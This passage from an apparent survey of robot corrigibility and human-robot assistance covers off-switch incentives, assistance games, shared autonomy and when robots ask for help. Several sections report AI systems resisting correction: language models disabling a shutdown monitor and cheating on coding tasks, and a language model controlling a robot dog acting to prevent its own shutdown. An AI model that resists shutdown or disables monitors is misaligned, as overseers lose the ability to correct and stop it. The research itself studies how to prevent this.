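The incentive to accept a stop can disappear if the robot treats its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defines a settled agent as one that assigns no value to human intervention as a way to correct its goal or its mistakes in pursuing that goal. For such an agent, the possibility of a stop is only an expected loss. If someone stops 5% of deliveries and each stop loses the robot 10 points, the expected loss is 0.5 points per delivery, and the robot would gain by preventing stops if doing so used fewer points than that.

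An agent can be sure of its goal without being settled in this sense. The arm might be certain that the person wants the laptop kept dry and still recognise that its camera sometimes misjudges where the laptop is. Suppose half of all stops are needless and lose 10 points each, while the other half each prevent an accident that would have lost 20. The average stop then gains 5 points, so the robot has reason to keep the button working. A designer may therefore find it easier to preserve a robot's doubts about its own perception and control than its doubts about a preference it has seen a thousand times. Clark's argument concerns incentives and doesn't predict how any particular machine will behave. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled agents are in practice.

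Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch game assumes a robot that is already trying to maximise what the person wants, and nobody knows how to guarantee this. If training has given the robot some other goal, uncertainty about the person's preferences gives it no reason to stop.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. The robot learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. Its incentive to defer comes from these rewards rather than from uncertainty about the person's goals, so its behaviour depends on whether the rewards were right. Two other proposals try to build acceptance of a stop into the robot's goal.

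### Ranking the stop above the task

The second paper by Benavoli and colleagues shows why no fixed bonus for complying with a stop is large enough to ensure that a robot always complies. Suppose complying earns 50 points, and ignoring the stop lets the robot make further deliveries worth 10 points each. Five deliveries would equal the bonus, and a sixth would make ignoring the stop the better choice. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer tell a good delivery from a bad one, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 4.

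Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot compare its options first by whether they respect the person's current instruction about stopping, and consider the task only to break ties. When nobody has asked for a stop, staying on must rank higher, so that the robot has no reason to bring about its own shutdown. They advise building this ranking in by hand, because if the training data don't record when people wanted a stop, the robot will learn a general preference for being on or for being off, whichever was more common.

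Nayebi develops the idea into five separately scored values, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the robot scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Caution, meaning that it avoids actions that close off future options.
5. The task itself.

The robot multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower values can never outweigh deference. If the task is worth between −20 and +20 points, one set that works is 84, 43, 42, 41 and 1 (assuming that an irreversible action always incurs the full caution penalty). Waiting then scores +84 for deference and acting scores −84, a difference of 168. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can shift the total by at most 84 + 41 + 40 = 165, so waiting always has the higher total. A finite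 weight is enough because the task score has an upper limit.

Nayebi's first theorem is that, in a single round, every optimal robot with such weights waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions. It does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds however reliable the person is and whatever each side knows. In the coffee example, the robot would wait even for someone who is wrong half the time, although waiting is then worth 2 points to that person and acting is worth 4.

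Corrigibility therefore doesn't ensure that the person benefits, and Nayebi proves that either is possible without the other. To show that people benefit on average, he also has to assume that the person always stops an action they would expect to be worse than stopping, and that switching off is not harmful on average. The second assumption may well be false for a robot that is balancing or holding something heavy.

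The guarantees are weaker when the robot has to learn these values. In a single round, the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the learned score's largest error across all situations, so a low average error isn't enough. One badly misjudged scene, such as one with an unusual laptop, could make the guarantee worthless.

A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to copies that the robot makes of itself, but it applies only to robots that give very little weight to future rewards. Every safety margin must be larger than 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible task score. The discount factor γ is how much the robot values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below one ninth. A robot that plans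 a delivery over many steps would normally need a γ close to 1.

The robot waits for approval whenever it can, but a controller that sends 200 commands a second can't ask about each one, so someone would have to decide which chunks of motion count as a single action. Nayebi leaves the continuous movements of robots to further work, so the proofs suit a planner choosing between whole deliveries better than they suit the motor control beneath it.

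### Scoring each action as if nobody could stop it

Hudson's method keeps the robot's original goal and changes how it scores each action. It has three steps:

1. Give the robot a free way to refuse a stop. It then has no reason to spend any effort on blocking stops in other ways.
2. For each action, predict how much the original goal would gain if the robot took that action and refused all stops. Reward the robot with that prediction as soon as it chooses, before anything happens.
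3. Add a small bonus for choosing to accept stops.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10, someone will stop half of all deliveries, and blocking the stop beforehand costs 1 point in lost time. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly and refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver directly and accept stops | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block stops first, then deliver, refusing stops | 9 | 9 |
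| Block stops first, then deliver, accepting stops | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to stop, and if a designer removes the option to refuse, it blocks stops beforehand. Under the transformed goal, the robot scores highest by delivering directly and accepting stops, because it receives its reward when it chooses and a later stop can't take that reward away.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't directly include its own survival, and that performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody requests a change. The robot also has no incentive to resist a stop partway through an action, such as when the mug is already moving. The proof assumes that the same action has the same results whichever goal the robot has, and it covers only requests that arrive through designated channels. The developers have to attach at least a small penalty to every other way of blocking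 a request, since the robot would otherwise be indifferent to it.

A real robot would need a network to predict the value of each action, like the one Physical Intelligence trained to estimate how far a task was from success. If those predictions are wrong, the robot will choose poor actions, but it will still get the bonus for accepting stops. An extended version covers agents the robot creates, though it assumes a known list of actions that would create agents without this property.

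The experimental evidence comes from software. In a simulated grid where the agent might receive a shutdown signal on its way to a target, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour, while standard training, extra rewards for accepting updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could, and 1% of the time when told instead to pursue the transformed goal.

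They still cheated on 92% of the tasks. The transformation made them accept correction but didn't change their bad goal. A coffee-delivery arm given the same treatment might rush the mug over the laptop on every delivery and stop each time someone objected. Hudson acknowledges that a robot can do serious damage before anyone has time to ask it to stop.

### A language model in control of a robot

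Physical tests of whether robots accept a stop are rare. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the physical result is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

The result is consistent with the off-switch theorem, whose main premise is that the robot maximises an uncertain estimate of what a person wants. Nobody had designed this model to do that. The result shows that a model can be capable enough to run a robot without reliably accepting a stop. A developer who wants the incentive from the off-switch game has to build it in and check that it is there.

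The trials also leave open why the model resisted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines earlier tests of this kind in software, where models had been told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that the models had resisted because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a larger study with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that the wording of the instruction mattered. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their most important rules.

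Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot dog's resistance, but some remained in the simulated trials. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the behaviour, though probably not all. A sentence in the coffee arm's prompt telling it to accept stops is worth including, but it isn't enough on its own.

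## Inferring a goal while working beside the person

In the off-switch game, the person makes one decision and the game ends. Most joint work lasts longer, and the person and the robot both act while the robot is still unsure of the goal. Suppose the person clears a space on the table while the arm holds the mug. If they slide the laptop to the left, they probably want the coffee on the right, and the arm can start moving that way before being told.

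Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the general assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states s, such as the positions of the mug, the laptop and the arm
- one set of actions for the person, aᴴ, and another for the robot, aᴿ
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ that only the person knows, such as where they want the mug
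- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that the person and the robot share
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both sides know
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

At every step, the person and the robot both see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where each R is the reward at one step.

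An assistance game differs from watching an expert in two ways. A robot that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game tries to get coffee for the person. The person also knows that the robot is learning, so they may act to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show the benefit of teaching a robot. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes the person is acting as such an expert would infer from the two staples that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each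 instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 points but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

The same paper tested this idea in a simulated navigation task. A teacher steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. The expert teacher took the most rewarding path. The instructive teacher chose the path with the highest value of

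w · Φ(path) − η × |Φ(path) − Φ(expected)|²

Here w · Φ(path) is the path's reward, and Φ(expected) lists the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with these preferences. The constant η sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive teacher also visited a second good spot.

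Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, with three or ten features, the robot learned more accurate rewards from the instructive teacher and behaved better afterwards. It did best when it expected a moderately reliable teacher. If it expected near-perfect choices, many different preferences predicted the same path, so the teacher could not help the robot tell them apart. The teachers were programs built with knowledge of how the robot learned, which real people usually lack.

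### Making the game solvable

An assistance game is hard to solve because each side's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary planner can solve it for both sides, using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. But at every step, this planner has to choose both the robot's action and a rule specifying what the person would do for every possible θ. With four actions per side and six possible goals, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 such rules, which combine with the robot's four actions to give 16,384 options.

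In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid this. Their planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already calculated how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. Since the person knows the goal, the planner can work out what they would do and compare only the robot's four actions. The person doesn't have to act perfectly, because the planner can use the noisily rational model instead of assuming they take the best action.

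The test was a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

In some solutions, the person teaches the robot in surprising ways. In one version, the robot starts by preparing meat, which goes into both a sandwich and a soup. If the person wants soup, they then prepare tomatoes, which only the soup contains. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because anyone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

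The approach works less well if the person doesn't teach the robot. In a test with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person chose actions with the robot's learning in mind. When the person cooked as if alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if they also made mistakes.

Cooking games have only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a block-building game, based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct change to the building earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

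An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose a promising action. It practises with a simulated person modelled partly on recordings of five real players.

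With that simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a real expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the extra blocks after the player broke one of them.

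This is the strongest evidence that assistance games can work with realistic numbers of goals. However, the method finds the best assistant for a fixed model of the person, so it doesn't plan for people who change their behaviour as they get to know the assistant. Mistakes are also easy to fix in Minecraft, where anyone can break a misplaced block, but a robot arm handling hot coffee may not be able to correct a wrong guess.

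### Sharing control of one arm

In *shared autonomy*, the person and the robot control the same arm. One important use is a wheelchair-mounted arm, which can move in six independent ways. A typical joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes to move, raise and turn the gripper. Eating with such an arm takes so much effort that people who own one generally don't try.

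The robot can reduce this effort by inferring the goal from the person's joystick inputs. It treats each input as a noisily rational choice and updates its belief about the goal, as it would after a comparison. The robot should count only the person's inputs as evidence. If it also counted the arm's motion, its own help could make it more confident in its first guess, even if that guess was wrong.

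The commonest way to combine the two sources of control is *policy blending*:

motion = share × robot's action + (1 − share) × person's input

The robot's share of the blend grows as it becomes more confident about the goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out two weaknesses of blending. Nothing checks the combined motion, which can fail even if both parts are sensible. If the person steers the mug round the left of the laptop and the robot plans to go round the right, an equal blend carries the mug straight over the laptop. Blending also gives no help until the robot is fairly sure of a single goal, which may not happen until the task is nearly over.

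Their alternative, *hindsight optimization*, can help with several goals at once. For each possible action, the robot calculates the remaining cost under every goal, and picks the action with the lowest average:

average cost = Σ P(goal) × cost of finishing from here, if that were the goal

Suppose two mugs stand at the far side of the table and each is equally likely to be the goal. Moving forward brings the arm one second closer to either. Moving diagonally toward the left-hand mug brings it 1.2 seconds closer to that one but 0.4 seconds further from the other, an average gain of 0.4 seconds. The robot therefore moves forward, and turns toward the left-hand mug only once it is more than 87.5% sure. The calculation is fast because it assumes the robot will learn the goal immediately after this step, but that assumption also means the robot never has a reason to ask the person what the goal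 is.

Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods in two studies. In the first, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with hindsight optimization than with blending, but they felt significantly less in control. They also tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not significant. One participant, who had become faster with hindsight optimization, still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

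The second study used a harder task. Participants had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a two-way joystick and three control modes. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied people, who also tried full manual control and full autonomy. Hindsight optimization led to more successful attempts than manual control or blending, and took less time, fewer mode switches and less joystick movement. Eight people never switched modes with it. Blending was significantly better than manual control only in joystick movement. It gave no help 69% of the time because its predictor's confidence was too low, and that confidence took 29 seconds on average to rise high enough. By then people had usually finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards.

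People felt less in control with each increase in the robot's help. They still preferred hindsight optimization to blending in this task, so people may accept a loss of control more readily when the work is difficult. Full autonomy was fastest, but the robot chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked full autonomy below manual control, though the difference was not significant.

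The robot in the study also failed to defer to people when it had a bite's position wrong. The position estimated from the camera was sometimes slightly off, and when people tried to adjust the fork, hindsight optimization kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect this kind of disagreement and help less.

### Handing back control

Both methods need a list of goals, and the robot may resist if the person's goal isn't on it. In an example from *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), the robot's list had a notepad and a roll of tape, but the person wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. The robot inferred with high confidence that the person was reaching for the notepad. The person kept steering toward the drawer while the robot steered toward the notepad, and the arm got stuck between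 them.

The solution relies on people repeating everyday tasks. The robot records how the person steers each time and trains three networks between uses. The first turns the latest joystick inputs into a guess about the task. The second predicts what the person would do next in that task, and the robot offers this as help. The third, trained on real recordings and distorted copies of them, estimates how closely the current inputs resemble any recorded earlier. This estimate sets the robot's share of control, so when someone does something new, the share falls toward zero and the person steers by hand.

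Ten people tested the system on a real arm. On two familiar goals, they steered for about the same share of the task as they did with a standard method that had the list of goals. They then taught the robot two new goals, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. After three to six repetitions of each, they steered for a smaller share of the task than they did without help. The robot could still help with the original goals after learning the new ones.

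The questionnaire covered trust and helpfulness but not whether people felt in control, so the study can't show whether saving effort again made people feel less in control. Jonnavittula and Losey also note that their method doesn't account for people adapting to the robot. Someone who comes to trust the robot may stop using the joystick, leaving it with little evidence of what they want today.

### A limit on what one action can tell the robot

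A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone can fail even when those people choose perfectly. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) demonstrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

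Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. If they do, the only correct move is to place a block at the side. If they want the tall shape, they could place it at the side or on top, so a robot that expects them to act as if alone gives each a probability of one half. After seeing a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

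From b = 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.4. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and places its own block at the side. The robot builds the tall shape in both cases whenever b is below one third.

Lazarski and Fisac call the limit an *inference ceiling*. It arises because the side is a perfectly good choice for both shapes. Raising β doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a person who never errs.

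The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the person to signal. The reasoning has four stages:

1. A person acting as if alone places any block that fits their shape.
2. A simple robot interprets the block on that assumption. It usually responds with the move that looks best, but not always.
3. A signalling person predicts the simple robot's response and chooses the block that leads to the best result.
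4. The final robot interprets the block as coming from the signalling person.

Let each correct block earn 1 point and each wrong one lose 1. With b = 0.25 and a β of 1 for the simple robot, the signalling person can expect these scores:

| Shape the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to avoid placing a block at the side, because the simple robot would respond with the wrong move 40% of the time. The best move is therefore different for each shape. If the person reliably makes the best move, the final robot can be certain when it sees a block at the side that they want the wide shape, even if it started out 99% sure they wanted the tall one.

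A less reliable person sends a weaker signal. In this example, a block at the side raises the robot's belief to 0.86 if the robot assumes the person's β is 5, but only to about 0.40, roughly the earlier ceiling, if it assumes β is 1.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has a signal that no other goal shares, and if signalling still lets the pair do as well as they could have if the robot had known the goal. The proof assumes perfectly rational players who agree on the robot's starting belief. If one action is the best signal for two goals, the robot learns only that the person wants one of them, and they leave such cases to future work.

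The test consisted only of calculations for two shapes and a single decision, over a range of starting beliefs and values of β, with no human participants. The paper calls the robot with the ceiling "incorrigible", but this means only that the person's choice of block can't steer it to the right shape. The game doesn't let the person stop the robot or take a block away.

### If people aren't signalling

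The main objection came seven years earlier, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019). A robot can mistakenly expect signals from a person who isn't sending any, or miss the signals of a person who is. Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake is at least as bad as the second in any game where the robot and the person share the reward.

The block example illustrates the proof. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and nobody makes errors. The table gives the share of games that end with the right shape.

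| | Person signals | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 62.5% |
| Robot expects no signals | 75% | 75% |

The robot that expects signals fails with people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, because it mistakes their arbitrary choice for a signal. Still, with these numbers it would do better overall if more than a third of people signalled, so the proof alone isn't enough to decide which robot to build.

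Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had steered through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants just played for points. Others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Two versions of a program then tried to infer which colours were safe, one assuming that the person was teaching and the other that they were just playing. Wrongly assuming that someone was teaching gave significantly worse results than wrongly assuming that they were just playing. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the version that assumed they were just playing did at least as well as the other.

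One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. But the program that expected signals still did better in simulations with that mixture, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that predicted people's moves more accurately didn't help the program infer the safe colours.

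Lazarski and Fisac reply that people's control over the outcome matters as well as the robot's accuracy. A robot that expects signals responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is wrong. In the block game, someone who wants the wide shape can get it from this robot but not from the other. This is a good argument for a robot that people use every day, since they could learn which actions it responds to. For a first meeting, Milli and Dragan's data are more relevant, and they favour the robot that expects no signals. However, their participants were teaching another person, not a robot whose responses they could watch.

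### Helping without inferring a goal

A robot could also avoid guessing the goal and instead try to give the person more influence over what happens. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this influence, or *empowerment*, as

influence = H(future state) − E[H(future state | person's action)]

H is entropy, as in the formula for choosing questions. Influence is high when many futures are possible and the person's action largely determines which one happens. If reaching left and reaching right reliably lead to different outcomes, and the person is equally likely to do either, they have one bit of influence. If the robot's arm is in the way and both actions lead to the same outcome, they have no influence.

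The robot learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. Its reward increases with how much knowing the action improves the prediction, and it plans ahead to keep the person's influence high over many steps. It must be able to observe the person's actions, but it doesn't need a list of goals or features.

Myers and colleagues tested this with simulated people. In a grid where the assistant could move obstacles out of the way, their method clearly beat an earlier empowerment method with five or more obstacles. In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred a reward function and 69 for one that moved at random. Its lead was smaller in the other two kitchens.

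They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high influence guarantees a certain level of reward for a noisily rational person. But the guarantee is an average over goals spread evenly across every possible outcome. Real people want a few particular things, and getting them often means giving up other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected their options might work against what they want. A robot arm might hold on to the mug because a person holding hot coffee can do less with that hand.

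Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that helped one user while a bystander pursued their own goals in the same grid. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts. For example, an arm that clears the table for its user could reduce the influence of the colleague sitting opposite by pushing everything in front of them.

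## Deciding when to act, ask or refuse

A robot can ask people what they want as well as infer it from what they do. But questions take up people's time and delay the task. If someone has to approve every movement a robot arm makes while fetching coffee, the arm may save them no effort.

According to decision theory, the robot should ask when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the drawbacks of interrupting the person and waiting.

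expected value with the answer − value of the best action without it > cost of asking

Suppose a white mug and a blue mug are on the table, and the person says "bring me the coffee". The robot is 70% sure they mean the white one. Bringing the right mug earns 10 points, and bringing the wrong one loses 5 because the robot has to take it back.

- Bringing the white mug without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5.
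- Asking someone who always answers correctly is worth 10, before counting the delay.

The answer is therefore worth 4.5 points. If each second of delay takes away half a point, as in the earlier examples, the robot should ask if it expects a reply within nine seconds. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking earns an average of 8.5 points before subtracting the delay, and the limit falls to six seconds.

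Suppose the robot is 95% sure about the white mug. Bringing it without asking is worth 9.25, which is more than the 8.5 it would get by asking and doing as told. Even if the person said "blue", the robot would still think the white mug was 68% likely to be right. An answer is only useful if it should change what the robot does. Information gain, the measure for choosing comparisons, doesn't account for this, because it includes any reduction in uncertainty, even if it doesn't matter for today's delivery.

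The off-switch game is a special case of this rule, with one proposed action and two possible answers. The game and the general rule both require the robot to judge how likely it is to be right, and a language model's own confidence may be a poor guide to that.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works as follows:

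1. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

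Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model's confidence is 0.55 for the white mug, 0.30 for the blue mug and 0.10 for a glass of water. Both mugs are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the confidences were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.03, it would bring the white mug without asking.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to set how many options to keep. Developers collect cases in which they know the right option, and record how much confidence the model gave it. Suppose they have 19 cases and want the right option to be kept 90% of the time. They use the second-lowest of the 19 confidences as the threshold. If the two lowest are 0.12 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20.

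This works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The robot discards the right option only if its confidence in that option falls in one of the two lowest places, which happens 10% of the time.

In general, let ε be the failure rate the developers will accept and N the number of past cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the confidence in the right option. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, q̂ is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂, and the guarantee is

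P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidences to be accurate. A worse model leads to a lower threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues applied the method to kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, two language models each chose the right plan in about 87% of cases. The robot needed help 67% of the time with one model and 86% of the time with the other, which favoured certain option letters regardless of the plans they labelled.

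Developers who use a single set of past cases could by chance get a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter setting, which makes the guarantee hold with 99% probability for the set they happened to collect. Labelling the cases took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

Longer tasks need another adjustment. If a robot had an independent 90% chance of being right at each of five steps, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. KnowNo scores each past task by the step where the robot was least confident, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

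In one test, a physical robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, about which the language model had only partial information. The arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their combined confidence reaches a set level, had about the same success rate but asked for help in every trial.

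### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of plan but not the movement that follows, so in the kitchen test the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, below the 85% target, even though it chose the right plan in 87%. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has described the scene to the language model correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that new cases resemble the ones the developers collected. If they collected those cases in kitchens with two mugs and the robot now works in an office with twenty, the threshold could be wrong without anyone noticing.

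The guarantee also holds only on average. A robot that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on easy requests and 50% of the time on hard ones. If a wrong option is the only one to reach the threshold, the robot carries it out without asking.

Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the stakes of each decision. With confidences of 0.55 and 0.30 in two options, the robot asks for help regardless of whether a wrong choice would mean lukewarm coffee or a soaked laptop. Developers can set a smaller ε for risky tasks, but the rule at the start of this section accounts for the consequences of each decision separately.

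### Help requests from models that control movement

KnowNo needs a short list of options, which a vision-language-action model doesn't provide. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) looked for signs of trouble in the motion the model generates. Their robot ran π0-FAST, a Physical Intelligence model that produces each short stretch of motion as a string of *tokens*, much as a language model produces text. Each token has a probability, so they could measure the model's uncertainty as it generated the motion.

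For each token, INSIGHT records four numbers: the entropy of the model's prediction, how unlikely the chosen token was, and two measures meant to separate ambiguity in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network uses the whole sequence of numbers to determine whether the robot should carry out the motion or ask for help.

Karli and colleagues trained this network in two ways. In one, an expert marked whether the robot's action at each step of every run helped with the task. In the other, the training data recorded only whether each run succeeded or failed, which takes much less work. They compared both with conformal prediction, which they set to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. The table shows the results for 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, judged against the expert's marks.

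| Method | Share of needed help it requested | Share of its requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on steps | 78% | 80% |
| INSIGHT, trained on whole runs | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal prediction, using entropy | 82% | 32% |

Conformal prediction met its guarantee, missing about 18% of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. It reduced each string of tokens to a single score, whereas INSIGHT could learn from the pattern of uncertainty within the string.

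The advantage shrank when the objects were unfamiliar or in new places. In these conditions, INSIGHT trained on steps requested only 43% of the help it needed, compared with 75% for conformal prediction, although INSIGHT's requests were still more often justified. This is worrying because a robot is more likely to need help in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The two kinds of training also affected when and how often the networks made requests. In runs that failed, the network trained on steps made its first request at about the sixth step on average, and the network trained on whole runs at about the eighth. In runs that succeeded, the network trained on steps made 0.71 requests per run, compared with 0.12 for the other. A designer might choose the network trained on steps for a robot that carries knives, because it makes requests sooner, and the one trained on whole runs for a robot that folds towels,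 because it interrupts people less.

INSIGHT needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work directly with models such as π0.5, which generate motion in another way. It also defines needing help in terms of progress on the task, not people's preferences. If the arm carried the mug smoothly over the laptop, the expert would probably mark every step as fine.

### Asking after a failure

Suppose the mug slips out of the gripper as the arm lifts it. The grip may have been too weak, the mug heavier than expected, or the handle slippery. Each cause needs a different remedy. The robot can act on its best guess, check its other sensors or ask someone.

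Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out the best choice for simulated failures like this one. They measured cost in retries. The right repair costs 1 and a wrong one costs 11 in total, because the robot has to undo it and start again. A question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then

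cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, since the expected loss is 4.8 for asking and 3 for acting. The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for each question. If the penalty falls to 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 82%. If it rises to 6, the robot should ask only when p is below 24%, and at 10 it should never ask.

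Before testing any robot model, Pathak and Krishna measured how much each sensor reveals about the cause. They trained classifiers on 2,000 simulated failures of each type. When an object had slipped from the gripper, a classifier using force data identified the cause 99% of the time, while the best one using camera images managed 55%. When the robot had failed to find an object, images were enough for 91%. (Part of this contrast is built in, because the simulator's images don't show weight, friction or grip strength.)

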